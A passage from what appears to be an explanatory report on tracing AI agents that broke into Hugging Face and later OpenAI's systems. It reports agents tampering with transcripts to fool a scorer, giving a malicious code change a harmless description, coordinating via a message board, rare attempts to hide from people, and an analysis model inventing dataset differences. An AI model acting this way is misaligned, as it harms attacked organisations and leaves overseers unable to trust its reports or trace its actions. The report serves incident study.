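Neither report describes anyone asking the agents what they had done. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model after the incident, and neither its researchers nor Wijk and colleagues could query it. A fresh copy would not have remembered the attack, and a copy given the transcript would have had to interpret it like any other reader.

The transcripts do suggest how testimony might have gone wrong, even with honest witnesses.

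- PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had inspired the others to use the board. In its reasoning, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Asked whether it had originated the practice, it might sincerely have said no.
- One agent lost part of its memory in a reset and later came across messages that it did not remember sending. Two of the 100 messages in the tracing test were its own forgotten ones.
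- The agent that impersonated another by accident had used the wrong name. A recipient asked who had sent the message could have named an innocent agent.

The evidence does not show whether the agents would also have lied to an investigator, so the case cannot confirm or contradict the experiments that used agents as witnesses. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but their aim was to fool the scorer. Searches for agents trying to hide from people found only rare and weak examples.

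The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. The model made mistakes that took the team some time to notice, such as leaving out a large amount of data and inventing differences between two datasets. Its analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team saw no sign that the model lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

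### The cases that stay unsolved

The break-in remained unsolved for four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It is unclear how long it would have stayed unsolved if the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems. Investigators can report how they traced an attack only if they found its source, so published investigations cannot show how often attribution fails.

The Hugging Face case was also unusually favourable for investigators. The company that ran the agents had also built the models, kept their written reasoning and handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, though many had gaps. An organisation that rents its agents from several suppliers might have none of these advantages. The other incidents of 2026 may have been harder or easier to trace. The two August reports do not cover Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July about breaches at three organisations, or the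 OpenAI agent that in June opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, so they do not describe how anyone found the responsible runs in those cases or how long it took.
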